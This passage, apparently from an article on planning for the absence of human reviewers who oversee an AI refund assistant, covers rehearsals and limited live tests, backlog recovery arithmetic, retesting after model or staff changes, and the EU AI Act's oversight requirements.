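San Francisco wants regulators to require robotaxi companies to run exercises that follow a similar sequence. SFMTA proposed tabletop exercises with city agencies, and road exercises where an agency asks for them. The city wants a requirement because, in its experience, companies cooperate best while waiting for a permit. Smith notes that he and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for plans covering overwhelmed remote assistants, and that in late 2024, a year before the blackout, a federal advisory committee had recommended analysing the loss of skills or labour.

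A limited live test follows the rehearsal. Software engineers call the deliberate creation of failures fault injection. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down randomly chosen servers while engineers are at work to respond. Losing a server usually does no harm because another can do the same job, but a customer who receives a wrongful refusal has already been harmed. The live test should therefore be smaller than the rehearsal.

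Suppose the shop takes eight reviewers off the queue for two hours of an eight-hour day but keeps them in the building. If requests arrive evenly, 200 come in during that time and the other four reviewers handle 80, which leaves 120 waiting. The full team then needs the remaining six hours to catch up, so the drill uses all of the day's spare capacity.

During those two hours, the software can hold most of the waiting requests and decide only a random sample of those under $20 by itself. The auditors then check all of these decisions and correct any mistakes.

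### Recovery takes longer than the absence

In the shop's five-day scenario, 480 requests a day go unread, so 2,400 are waiting when the eight reviewers return. The full team can clear 160 of them a day on top of its normal work, so clearing the backlog takes 15 days. If one reviewer does not come back, it takes 30 days. If two do not, the remaining ten can handle only the 800 requests that arrive each day, and the backlog never shrinks.

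If the reviewers take the oldest requests first, the longest wait is three days. About three-quarters of customers' total waiting time falls after the eight have returned. A drill that ended on the day they came back would miss most of the harm, so the shop should keep measuring until the queue is empty.

Working faster would shorten the recovery. If each of the 12 reviewers handled 100 requests a day instead of 80, they would clear the queue in six days. They might also check less carefully, so auditors should compare their error rate with that of an ordinary week.

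Someone must also switch off the emergency rules. DORA's detailed rules require each recovery plan to set out the conditions for ending the plan as well as for starting it, and tests must check whether normal operation can resume. Knight Capital's costly weekend exercise in 2011 shows that a drill can do damage after it ends. The shop should confirm that it has restored every setting, removed all test data and corrected every decision the auditors found wrong.

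### Repeat the drill when the model or the staff change

A drill tests one version of the model and one group of reviewers. Suppose a better model halves the shop's escalations to 400 a day, and the shop cuts its reviewers from 12 to six. At 80 requests each, they can handle 480 a day, which leaves the same proportion of spare capacity as before. But the requests that still reach reviewers are the harder ones. If these take longer and each reviewer can handle only 60 a day, the team can handle 360 and falls behind even with everyone at work.

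The European Union requires financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to the systems that support their critical or important functions. ESMA's non-binding guidance on trading algorithms covers a broader range of changes. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms should retest after any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk profile. The Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) dates the guidance to 26 February 2026.

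For a language model, this standard would cover a new version from the supplier, rewritten instructions, a different escalation threshold and access to a new payment tool. The shop should add staff changes, which rules written for software tend to leave out. If a contractor takes over reviewing or one of the two Polish speakers resigns, the old results no longer apply, even if nobody has changed the model.

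### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. That class would probably include a system like Michigan's, which decided whether people had to repay benefits, but not a shop's refund assistant.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires companies to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule its output, and stop it "in a safe state". *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

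Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a plan for the overseers' absence. Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An organisation might comply with both articles on an ordinary day and still not know what to do if most of its overseers fell ill. Running a system with nobody available to oversee it would be hard to defend, since people must be able to oversee it while it is in use. Article 26 also requires organisations to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. For a high-risk system, stopping or holding cases therefore looks legally safer than letting the system decide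 alone.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, also postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Most systems in use before those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

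### What a drill can miss

Staff who know a drill is under way may work harder, read more carefully and postpone their breaks. The shop can reduce this effect by telling them that a drill will take place in the next three months without giving the date. It can't remove the effect, because the reviewers will notice when eight colleagues leave the queue. Managers may also choose a quiet week, which makes the result look better than it would in December.

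A drill may miss rare harms. Suppose the live test lets the model decide 400 small requests on its own and the auditors find no severe errors. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or six severe errors a day if the model decided all 800 escalations. That estimate assumes that large requests go wrong no more often than small ones, which a test of small requests cannot establish. Planted cases can only check whether the system handles dangers that somebody has already thought of.

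Conditions outside the shop also stay normal during a drill. If the shop plans to borrow reviewers from a contractor, the contractor will send them. In a pandemic, the contractor's staff would be at home too, and its other clients would be asking for the same people. Five days is too short for a shortage of new examples to degrade the model, or for dishonest customers to learn which requests nobody reads.
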